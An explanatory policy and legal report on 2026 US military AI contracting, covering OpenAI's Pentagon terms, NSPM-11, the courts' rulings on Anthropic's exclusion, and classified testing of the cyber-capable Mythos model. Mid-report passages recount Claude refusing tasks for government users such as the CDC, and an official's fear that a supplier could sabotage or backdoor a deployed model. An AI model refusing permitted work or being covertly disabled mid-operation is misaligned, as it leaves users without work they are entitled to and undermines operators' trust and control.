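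OpenAI said this would not matter because the contract refers to the rules "as they exist today". Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, said the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that a court would read the contract differently. In 1911, the Supreme Court let a railway stop honouring lifetime passes it had granted in 1871, because Congress had since banned free travel. In 1996, the court read a promise to comply with "all applicable statutes" as covering statutes that Congress passed later. Companies that want to fix the law at the date of signing use an explicit freezing clause, and the contract excerpts OpenAI has published do not contain one.

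These precedents give Howard and Versweyveld's conclusion only limited support, because they mostly concern law that became stricter after the parties signed, while the fear about OpenAI's contract is that the Pentagon's rules will become looser. Under the railway case, two parties could still agree on a limit tighter than the law. The contract's wording is better evidence. It cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 by date, but only in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment. OpenAI could argue that this fixes the testing standard. It has a much weaker case that the contract fixes the amount of human control, which depends on undated "Department policy". Howard and Versweyveld acknowledge that an unpublished part of the contract might settle the matter.

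The surveillance terms improved within days. The original text barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On March 2, after criticism, OpenAI announced an addition that prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of "U.S. persons or nationals", including through personal data that the government has bought. Amodei had described the use of purchased data as a gap. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the service without a new agreement.

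The addition covers only intentional surveillance, so it may not apply to information about Americans that an agency gathers while looking for someone else. It also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so the Pentagon could read it as adding nothing to those laws. But the sentence on bought data would be pointless if it banned only what was already illegal, and courts generally try to give every clause some effect. If that sentence does go further, the Pentagon gave OpenAI a limit beyond existing law within a week of punishing Anthropic for insisting on one.

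| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms | A bare "any lawful use" term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling Americans from bought data | Forbidden | Forbidden if deliberate | Allowed where lawful |
| Fully autonomous weapons | Forbidden until models are reliable and guardrails exist | Forbidden where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Allowed where lawful |
| If the Pentagon loosens its weapons policy | The limit stays | The limit probably loosens too | The limit loosens too |

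OpenAI puts more trust in its technical controls. The model runs only in the cloud, with filters that OpenAI maintains and updates, so the company can detect some misuse itself. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, where a lost connection could not disable it. Cloud-only deployment rules out that design, but a model in a data centre could still pick targets and send them to weapons over a network. Just Security observes that AI is already automating or advising on steps before anyone fires a weapon, and that autonomy may come to lie in the network more than in any single drone.

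OpenAI's remedy for a violation is to end the contract. In Bovens's terms, the company can obtain some of the facts, judge them and impose a consequence, which is more than most outsiders can do. But it would be acting against an important customer, and it had just seen how that customer treated a supplier that refused.

In May the Pentagon announced further agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, which does not give their terms. Amodei had said the department would deal only with companies that accepted "any lawful use", so the eight presumably accepted some version of that condition. Each may also have obtained limits like OpenAI's, depending on its contract.

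### NSPM-11, clause by clause

On June 5 Trump extended the Pentagon's position to all national security agencies, including the intelligence services. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets policy under four headings (adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability) and gives agencies tasks, most due within 90 or 120 days.

**Control of the system.** Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that personnel depend on, unless the government knows and approves. A contract can forbid a supplier to switch off a hosted model, but the supplier could still do so as long as the model runs on servers it controls. To remove that ability, the government would have to hold the weights on its own machines.

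This clause is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety filters and says it will update them. If an update makes the model refuse more requests, an official could call that degrading the system. Unless the government approves such updates in advance, OpenAI has less discretion than it announced. The clause could also delay repairs that everyone wants, such as fixing a fault that lets outsiders extract secret data.

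The phrase "any lawful use" does not appear in the memorandum, which several summaries overlook. Klare, for example, describes the memorandum as requiring agencies to end programmes with "unauthorized corporate provisions". The text forbids suppliers from interfering with a working system, but it does not clearly forbid agencies from agreeing in writing to limits on use. Such a limit could remain in a written agreement, but the supplier would need government approval to enforce it by blocking the customer.

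Agency heads must terminate contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The memorandum also covers subcontractors, so a company could not avoid it by selling through Palantir or Amazon. Trump did not define how many incidents make a pattern, or whether refusing a term in a negotiation counts as an incident. The government could already end most ordinary contracts for its own convenience, but the memorandum requires agencies to do so in these cases.

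Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year for needs such as testing, threat intelligence or urgent operations. The agency head must report each one within 30 days to two of the president's advisers, but the memorandum does not require a report to Congress. Breaking Defense read the termination clause as aimed at Anthropic and the exception as a way to allow Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the NSA was using.

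The memorandum required the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to revise their purchasing within 120 days so that they could quickly bring in the best models from more than one company. This is its least controversial part. It protects the military if a supplier fails, raises its prices or falls behind. It also weakens any company's power to insist on limits on how its models are used, because an agency can move the work to a competitor with fewer objections.

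**Surveillance and accountability.** Under the memorandum, national security agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban repeats existing law, so it does not close the legal gap over data that agencies buy. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance. Like most presidential orders, the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court, so anyone who suspects a violation would have to rely on another law.

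Trump ordered a classified annex to the memorandum within 90 days. He also told the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies to offer willing AI companies help with vetting staff, testing their defences and preventing distillation, in which a rival copies a model's abilities by training on its answers. The White House had accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation in April, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The memorandum therefore aims for both uninterrupted use and protection from theft, two of the goals behind the phrase "national asset".

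### What went with NSM-25

The memorandum also rescinds President Biden's NSM-25 and its associated guidance. Biden, too, wanted agencies to use more AI, and NSM-25's opening lines set out that aim together with protection for human rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety. A public framework turned these aims into rules. It banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or removing humans from critical steps in a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons. It also listed "high-impact" uses that needed extra scrutiny, set minimum risk-management practices for them, and required agencies to keep inventories of them.

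| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | A specific list | General bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance | List lost, general bans added |
| High-impact uses | Extra scrutiny and minimum practices | Left to a later governance policy | Lost unless the policy restores them |
| Reporting | Inventories of high-impact uses | Reports on contract exceptions; other reporting left to the later policy | Inventories lost for now, one internal report added |
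| Testing of frontier models | Voluntary, through a civilian standards body | Agencies develop their own methods and a test range | Moved towards the security agencies |
| Human responsibility | Required | Required, through the chain of command | Kept |
| Classified annex | Yes | Yes | Kept, with new contents |
| Suppliers' conduct | No comparable rule | No interference with working systems; contracts end for repeated non-compliance | Added |

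The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American civil liberties group, objected most to the loss of the framework. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC accuses the administration of giving lip service to constitutional rights while telling agencies almost nothing about how to protect them. It also objected that parts of the memorandum refer to the privacy of "American citizens", although the Constitution and privacy laws also protect many non-citizens in the United States. OpenAI's contract is better on this point because its surveillance clause covers "U.S. persons".

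Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon by then, saw "more continuity than change". Experts from both parties had long wanted commanders to remain responsible for how the military uses AI, and the new memorandum keeps that principle. But he argued that an accountability system that depends on the chain of command works only if those in command respect outside checks, and he thought this White House had spent eighteen months showing that it did not. He also asked what the United States gained by depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies.

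Nguyen was more favourable. In his view, the government depends on technology it did not build and cannot replicate, so it needs contracts and tests that let it trust what it buys. He approved of bringing testing into the security agencies, provided they have the staff and equipment for it. Rocco was similarly favourable in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

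EPIC and Horowitz disagree less than their headlines suggest, because he compared principles, many of which survived, while EPIC compared rules, most of which did not. Rules matter more for holding an agency to account, because an inspector can check whether it kept an inventory but will struggle to prove that it took too little care over civil liberties. The governance policy that officials had 90 days to write could restore some of what Trump had rescinded, because he told them to keep it as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies.

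### The directive due in September

Trump gave Hegseth until September 3 to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed review cycle. Horowitz thought an update made sense, given how fast the technology was changing.

Senator Gallego (2026) worried about the haste and asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons, or software that recommends targets, from killing American troops. He warned that an accident could lead allies to restrict American bases or flights, so an adversary would have a motive to cause one by manipulating a system the military had fielded too quickly. The Pentagon had not been forthcoming about the existing rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a spokesperson said the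 department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put the main requirements into law. Its draft defence bill, finished on June 10, would make the existing review process a statutory duty, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it with a new directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft also spells out what human judgement requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft was less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills, and it gave much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wanted to cut by two thirds.

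The updated directive was still pending on July 24, when Just Security published its proposals for clearer definitions. By early December there was no sign of a published version, or of the governance policy due on the same day. Officials may still have met the deadline, because they could have issued either document internally and completed the classified annex without telling anyone outside the government.

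The 120-day tasks, due on October 3, are even harder to check because most of them, such as revising procurement and exchanging data between agencies, need not produce a public document. Trump mentioned publication for only two: a strategy for managing AI risks, and a set of standard testing methods, which agencies would publish "where appropriate".

The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract also depends on the directive. Outsiders can read the 2023 version, but if the Pentagon has replaced it with an unpublished one, they cannot tell what the clause still forbids.

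## March to November 2026: Courts rule on the exclusion of Anthropic

Anthropic challenged its exclusion in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws against it. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco set aside the designation under one law and found that the government had illegally punished the company for its views. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, which was enough to keep Anthropic out of defence work.

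Two laws let the Pentagon shut out a technology supplier that poses a "supply chain risk". Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010, out of concern that a globalised computer industry had left military networks open to attack. Other agencies can also use the newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The laws word their definitions of the risk slightly differently, and the rulings in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) partly depend on that difference.

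| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
| With what result | They surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | They surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the function, use or operation of the product or its data |
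| Notice | To committees of Congress | To the supplier, with a chance to respond, before the decision; the agency head may delay it for an urgent national security interest |
| Court | A federal district court, then a regional appeals court | Only the D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days |
| Reach | Supplies for the Pentagon's national security systems, including through subcontractors | The agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work |

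Under either law, the Secretary must first find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

### From the determination to the removal order

Hegseth signed his determination on March 3, relying on a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had written the day before. The memorandum gave the written reasons for the ban three days after President Trump and Hegseth had announced it on social media on February 27. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it received notice on March 4 but did not get the determination until March 19.

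On March 6 (March 5 according to the San Francisco ruling), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors' defence work. Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9.

On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the § 3252 designation, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA one. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the D.C. judges expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm. According to MeriTalk, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets AI during a war.

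The judges agreed to hear the case quickly, but the 180 days ran out at the start of September, about three weeks before they ruled. Hegseth had rejected Anthropic's request for reconsideration on June 3.

### What the San Francisco judge found

Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, perhaps through a hidden "backdoor". In court the government backed away from this claim. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see into, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. An installed model stays the same until a new version replaces it completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before anyone uses it in operations.

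These findings also show how little Anthropic could do to enforce the two limits it was defending, which were purely contractual. The company could not directly see how the military used Claude. The government version recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores. If the Pentagon had used Claude to profile Americans, the company would probably have learned of it from a leak, if at all.

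Without the backdoor theory, the government's case rested on distrust of Anthropic. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began dealing with the Pentagon in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic, which the First Amendment forbids. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the § 3252 definition, that the government should have heard the company before acting, and that the designation was arbitrary. The record did not show which less intrusive measures officials had considered. Before March 2 the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic, and it had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

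Gellis and Masnick (2026) report that Lin cancelled the § 3252 designation and issued a permanent injunction. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Section 3252 does not authorise a ban on unrelated business or on sales to other agencies. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and she did not order it to buy Claude.

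### One word in the D.C. Circuit

The D.C. Circuit considered only the FASCSA exclusion and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Anthropic had argued that the law targets hostile states and other bad actors, but Katsas read "manipulate" in a neutral dictionary sense, as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow it. This account of the definitions comes from *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

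Under those two definitions, Anthropic controls how the product works because it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and each refusal denies the user a function. The company's good intentions are irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but said that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic could build new restrictions into each one.

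Katsas relied on incidents in which Claude's restrictions had stopped it from performing tasks for government users, which had happened more than once, and on a dispute over its use in a military operation abroad. Both look weaker as evidence alongside the findings in San Francisco. The government's lawyers there repeatedly cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but that agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

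The operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in the operation, and Michael feared that the company might disable its software. Anthropic described the episode as a misunderstanding. According to Lin's ruling, it was undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the exclusion that Anthropic did not object to the contractor's use of Claude.

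Michael's best evidence was his account of a December 2025 meeting. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. A commander could reasonably object to phoning a supplier during an operation. That requirement is a reason to refuse the contract or buy from another company, but the court still had to decide whether it made Anthropic a supply chain risk.

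In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read "manipulate" together with the terms listed with it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She argued that in this list the word refers to deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception. Bot Mutiny quotes her conclusion that Congress did not mean to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

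Suppose a company sells the Pentagon software for searching satellite images. The contract forbids using it to track people inside the United States, and the software openly blocks such searches. Officials knew this when they signed, but now they want the limit removed, and the company has declined.

- **Under § 3252**, as Lin applied it, the Pentagon would struggle to call the company a risk, because an open limit in a signed contract is not an adversary's subversion.
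- **On the majority's reading of FASCSA**, the company controls the product and declines to allow a function, so the definition fits. Hegseth would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that nothing milder would do.
- **On Henderson's reading**, FASCSA does not apply because the company deceived nobody. The Pentagon can let the contract end and buy other software.

Henderson and the majority would both apply FASCSA if the company had hidden the block in its code and lied about it. The majority's reasoning could still apply if the limit existed only in writing, because the company, like almost any software supplier, could build the limit into its next version.

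The wording partly supports Katsas. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010, and "manipulate" where it had written "subvert", and a court should assume that Congress meant something by the changes. An honest restriction can also make an operation fail as badly as sabotage would. But if "manipulate" just means "control", every software maker manipulates its own product, and Congress had little reason to mention sabotage or malice. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

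On the majority's reading, the real limit on the Secretary is the requirement that no less intrusive measure would work. Katsas deferred to Hegseth on this too. Hegseth had preferred a "clean break" to the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Katsas's view that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. A Secretary can nearly always find that a case-by-case inquiry would be slow and expensive.

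### Notice and free speech

FASCSA normally entitles a supplier to a hearing before the decision. Hegseth skipped it by citing an urgent national security interest. The majority held that any mistake in doing so was harmless, because Anthropic received the Pentagon's materials on March 19 and responded, and Hegseth denied reconsideration on June 3. It also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claim, reasoning that the need for speed justified hearing the company afterwards.

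If the Pentagon treated the satellite-image company the same way, the company would learn of its exclusion by email, receive the reasons two weeks later and make its case to the official who had already decided against it. If he refused to change his mind, his refusal would count as evidence that an earlier hearing would have made no difference. A supplier could therefore show that the timing mattered only by persuading him, in which case it would no longer need to go to court.

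Anthropic did have some warning, because it had been negotiating for months and Hegseth had directly threatened it with the designation on February 24. An earlier hearing might well have changed nothing. But the claim of urgency is hard to believe when Hegseth also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Lin found that the government had shown no urgency that justified acting before a hearing.

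The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government had harmed it, and that the speech was the reason for the harm. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports that the D.C. majority accepted the first two points but not the third. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon bought its products. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only when the company finally refused the "any lawful use" term. Henderson did not rule on the question, because she would have decided the case on the statute.

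This sequence is good evidence that the refusal triggered the break, but weaker evidence of why the Pentagon chose this penalty. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude without declaring Anthropic a security threat, and Michael's memorandum lists the company's dealings with the press among the factors that raised the risk. In his February 27 post, Hegseth attacked both the refusal and the company's "ideology". Katsas gave more weight to the refusal, and Lin to the hostility toward the company. Lin was also judging the two social media orders, which went much further than the FASCSA exclusion, so she had more evidence of a wish to punish.

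The rulings are compatible on the definitions. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower § 3252 wording, but said they did not control its own review under FASCSA. But on free speech, the courts reached opposite conclusions from much of the same evidence.

### What contractors can still do

The exclusion covers the Pentagon and contractors' work for it, so a contractor can still use Claude in work for other customers. The boundary is much less clear for a company that uses Claude as an everyday tool.

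During the San Francisco case, Justice Department lawyers said that the § 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software even for a national security system. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* also records their assurance that contractors could use it for commercial work and for other federal agencies. But those statements concerned the designation that Lin later cancelled, so contractors cannot safely assume that FASCSA allows the same uses, particularly since the removal order applies to all defence contracts.

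An aircraft maker whose engineers use Claude to write code for both an airliner and a fighter, for example, may keep using it for the airliner. But it would have to establish which engineers used Claude, whether any of Claude's code ended up in the fighter, and whether its suppliers had used Claude in their work on the fighter. Dropping Claude everywhere might be cheaper. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

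The "clean break" therefore meant that Hegseth did not have to examine how each contractor used Claude, and the contractors had to do it themselves. If enough of them stop using Claude to be safe, the exclusion will have some of the same effect as the general ban on doing business with Anthropic, which Lin struck down. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It has an interest in giving a high figure, but contractors had good reason to drop Claude even where the law allowed them to keep using it.

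CCIA worries about suppliers other than Anthropic. Commercial software licences routinely restrict what customers may do, and a company that sells to both businesses and the military now has to consider whether enforcing an ordinary licence term could make it a security risk. The majority's definition gives suppliers no way to tell beforehand which terms might interest a Secretary of Defense, though most never will.

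### The government keeps using Anthropic's models

On March 2, Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat. On the morning of March 4, the day the company received its notice, he emailed Amodei about new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin found the two statements difficult to reconcile.

In April Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, its newest model, which finds software flaws. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun deploying it, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it. Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials on April 17. The government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it would seek to work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

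NASA could use Claude because Anthropic's exclusion under FASCSA covered only the Pentagon's supply chain, and Lin's March injunction had blocked the wider ban. The administration then removed the labels and cleared other agencies to use Claude again, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. The NSA's use is harder to explain because the agency is part of the Pentagon, where the exclusion remained in force. The Air Force reportedly told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products and then suspended the instruction.

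Officials may have had a sensible reason for treating the NSA differently. An agency that uses a model to look for software flaws can check its findings and tolerate a refusal, whereas a commander planning a strike may not have time to check the output or deal with a refusal. NSPM-11, the June memorandum, also allows exceptions for such needs. But if officials could weigh the risk for one agency and one model, they could have done so for others, which undermines the finding that nothing short of full exclusion was reasonably available. Treating the NSA differently also fits badly with the majority's concern about new versions, since Mythos was a new model from the company whose future models the Pentagon said it could not trust.

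### The petition for rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes four arguments:

- The majority's definition gives the Secretary almost unchecked power over all contractors, with no evidence of bad motive.
- Hegseth justified skipping the hearing in a single sentence, and the error was not harmless.
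- An American company received less protection than the government gives groups it accuses of being foreign terrorist organisations.
- Hegseth's own words were evidence of retaliation.

The argument about terrorist organisations is more persuasive than it sounds, because the D.C. Circuit itself has required notice before some national security designations unless the government shows a particular need for secrecy or speed. Anthropic argues that Hegseth showed no such need.

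Fifteen groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic before the September ruling, compared with one for the government. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, retired military leaders, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, joined others in urging the full court to take the case. These briefs show that the ruling alarmed people well beyond the technology industry, but they do not bind the judges.

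The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, treated the petition for a full-court rehearing as undecided on November 20. Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018, but three cases are a small sample and full-court rehearings are rare. If the court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

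### What judicial review achieved

The lawsuits revealed facts that the Pentagon would not have volunteered. Outsiders would probably not otherwise have seen Michael's memorandum or his email of March 4, or learned that Anthropic could not monitor how the military used Claude. The courts did well on Bovens's first question, who can obtain the facts, even though the subject was military.

The courts were much less willing to judge the facts once the law gave the Secretary broad discretion. Lin found that the evidence did not support the fear of sabotage. The D.C. majority defined risk as requiring only that the company could restrict its own product, so it did not need to find that Anthropic would sabotage anything. It then deferred to the Secretary on most of the remaining questions. A government that can choose between two such laws will prefer the one with the broader definition and a single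 reviewing court.

Judge Lin's orders reopened the civilian market to Anthropic and stopped Hegseth from cutting it off from every company that supplies the military. But the exclusion from defence work applied from March onwards, and a court victory after the 180 days would have come too late to prevent the removal.

The ruling also affects the suppliers who replaced Anthropic. Henderson warned that Anthropic's presumed successor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated too. OpenAI is more exposed than Anthropic was in one respect, because its filters can block a request. On the majority's reading, a filter that stops a lawful military task denies the Pentagon a function of the product. OpenAI can point out that the Pentagon agreed to those filters, but the Pentagon had also used Claude since March 2025 under the two limits it later treated as a security risk.

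## April to September 2026: Testing before release moves behind classification

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model that it considered too good at hacking for general release. The next day, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the company's exclusion from defence work. CAISI, a civilian body that published some of its findings, was then the government's main tester of AI models. By September the National Security Agency (NSA) had taken over as the lead tester. It had to build a classified benchmark, and it had a set of rules that only the participating companies had seen.

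### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic describes Claude Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that is strong in cybersecurity because of its skill with code, since a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find the flaws in it. Mythos had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about and so have not fixed), which an attacker with the same model could also have found.

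Anthropic therefore offered the model to selected organisations, including Amazon Web Services, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable tool. The model cost $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to it and $125 per million it produced. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread soon, so the programme could give defenders only a head start.

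The company also published a 244-page model card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. It was the company's first for a model it was not releasing commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos continued the trend in capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. It improved significantly on simulated attacks that require many steps in sequence.

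Access to Mythos was uneven within the US government. In late April the NSA and CAISI could use it, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Anthropic was distributing the model for defence, and CISA has a purely defensive job, which includes helping to protect civilian government networks.

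That spring the White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to give the model to 70 more organisations, on top of the 50 that already had it. *US to evaluate upcoming models* gives two reasons: national security, and doubt that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both these users and the government. The second is a customer's concern about slower service. Anthropic did not say whether it would challenge the administration's authority to limit distribution. By June, Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) put the number of organisations at 150, so the programme seems to have grown anyway.

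### What the public evidence showed

Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, because a reputation for having the most dangerous model is good advertising. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. In June, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed all the public evidence the group could find.

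Epoch treated discovering a vulnerability and exploiting it as separate skills. Discovering one means noticing that a program does something unsafe, for example when it receives an unusually long password. Exploiting it means writing code that uses the vulnerability to take control of the machine or steal data. Many vulnerabilities are of little use to an attacker until someone writes that code.

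Epoch found a real and large jump in exploiting flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and well ahead of GPT-5.5, though the two tied on some other tests. The evidence on finding flaws was unclear. Newly catalogued flaws rose sharply after Glasswing began, but Glasswing was a programme worth more than $100 million, so spending on the search had also risen sharply. More people searching harder with an older model might also have found more flaws.

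Anthropic therefore had good reason to be cautious about attackers, but weaker public evidence of how much Mythos was helping defenders. A seven-month lead also limits what holding back one model can achieve. At the usual pace, other models would have matched Mythos by about November, but OpenAI and other developers had introduced models with similar capabilities by August.

### Three more companies agree to CAISI's tests

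On May 5 the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had preferred rapid innovation without guardrails. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024, when CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute. The Miami Herald reported that CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

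Like Anthropic's earlier agreement, the new agreements did not let officials stop a release. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* notes that the reviews could still affect how and when a model reaches the public. If CAISI tells a developer that its model can attack a power company, the developer has reasons to add safeguards, including that a government body also knows this.

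CAISI's position was less secure than the announcement suggested. The Washington Post reported in May that the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, had discussed having the Pentagon lead safety testing for AI that federal, state and local governments use.

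### The executive order of June 2

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on the subject in late May, but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to do anything that would reduce America's lead over China. The draft had given the government up to 90 days with a model before release, and the version he signed on June 2 gives it up to 30. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI who had reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the two versions as nearly identical. If so, the argument inside the White House was mostly about delay rather than the classified tests.

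Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which covers frontier models, begins by requiring a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models' hacking ability. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop it. They had to consult the Commerce Department through its standards institute, which includes CAISI, but Commerce is not in charge.

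The same agencies then set a threshold on the benchmark, and a model that passes it is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting other officials, including the director of CISA. The wording is loose and could mean that the director decides only where the threshold lies. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, read it as also covering the designation of models, as do most reporters. Only "advanced cyber capabilities" count, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon would fall below the threshold.

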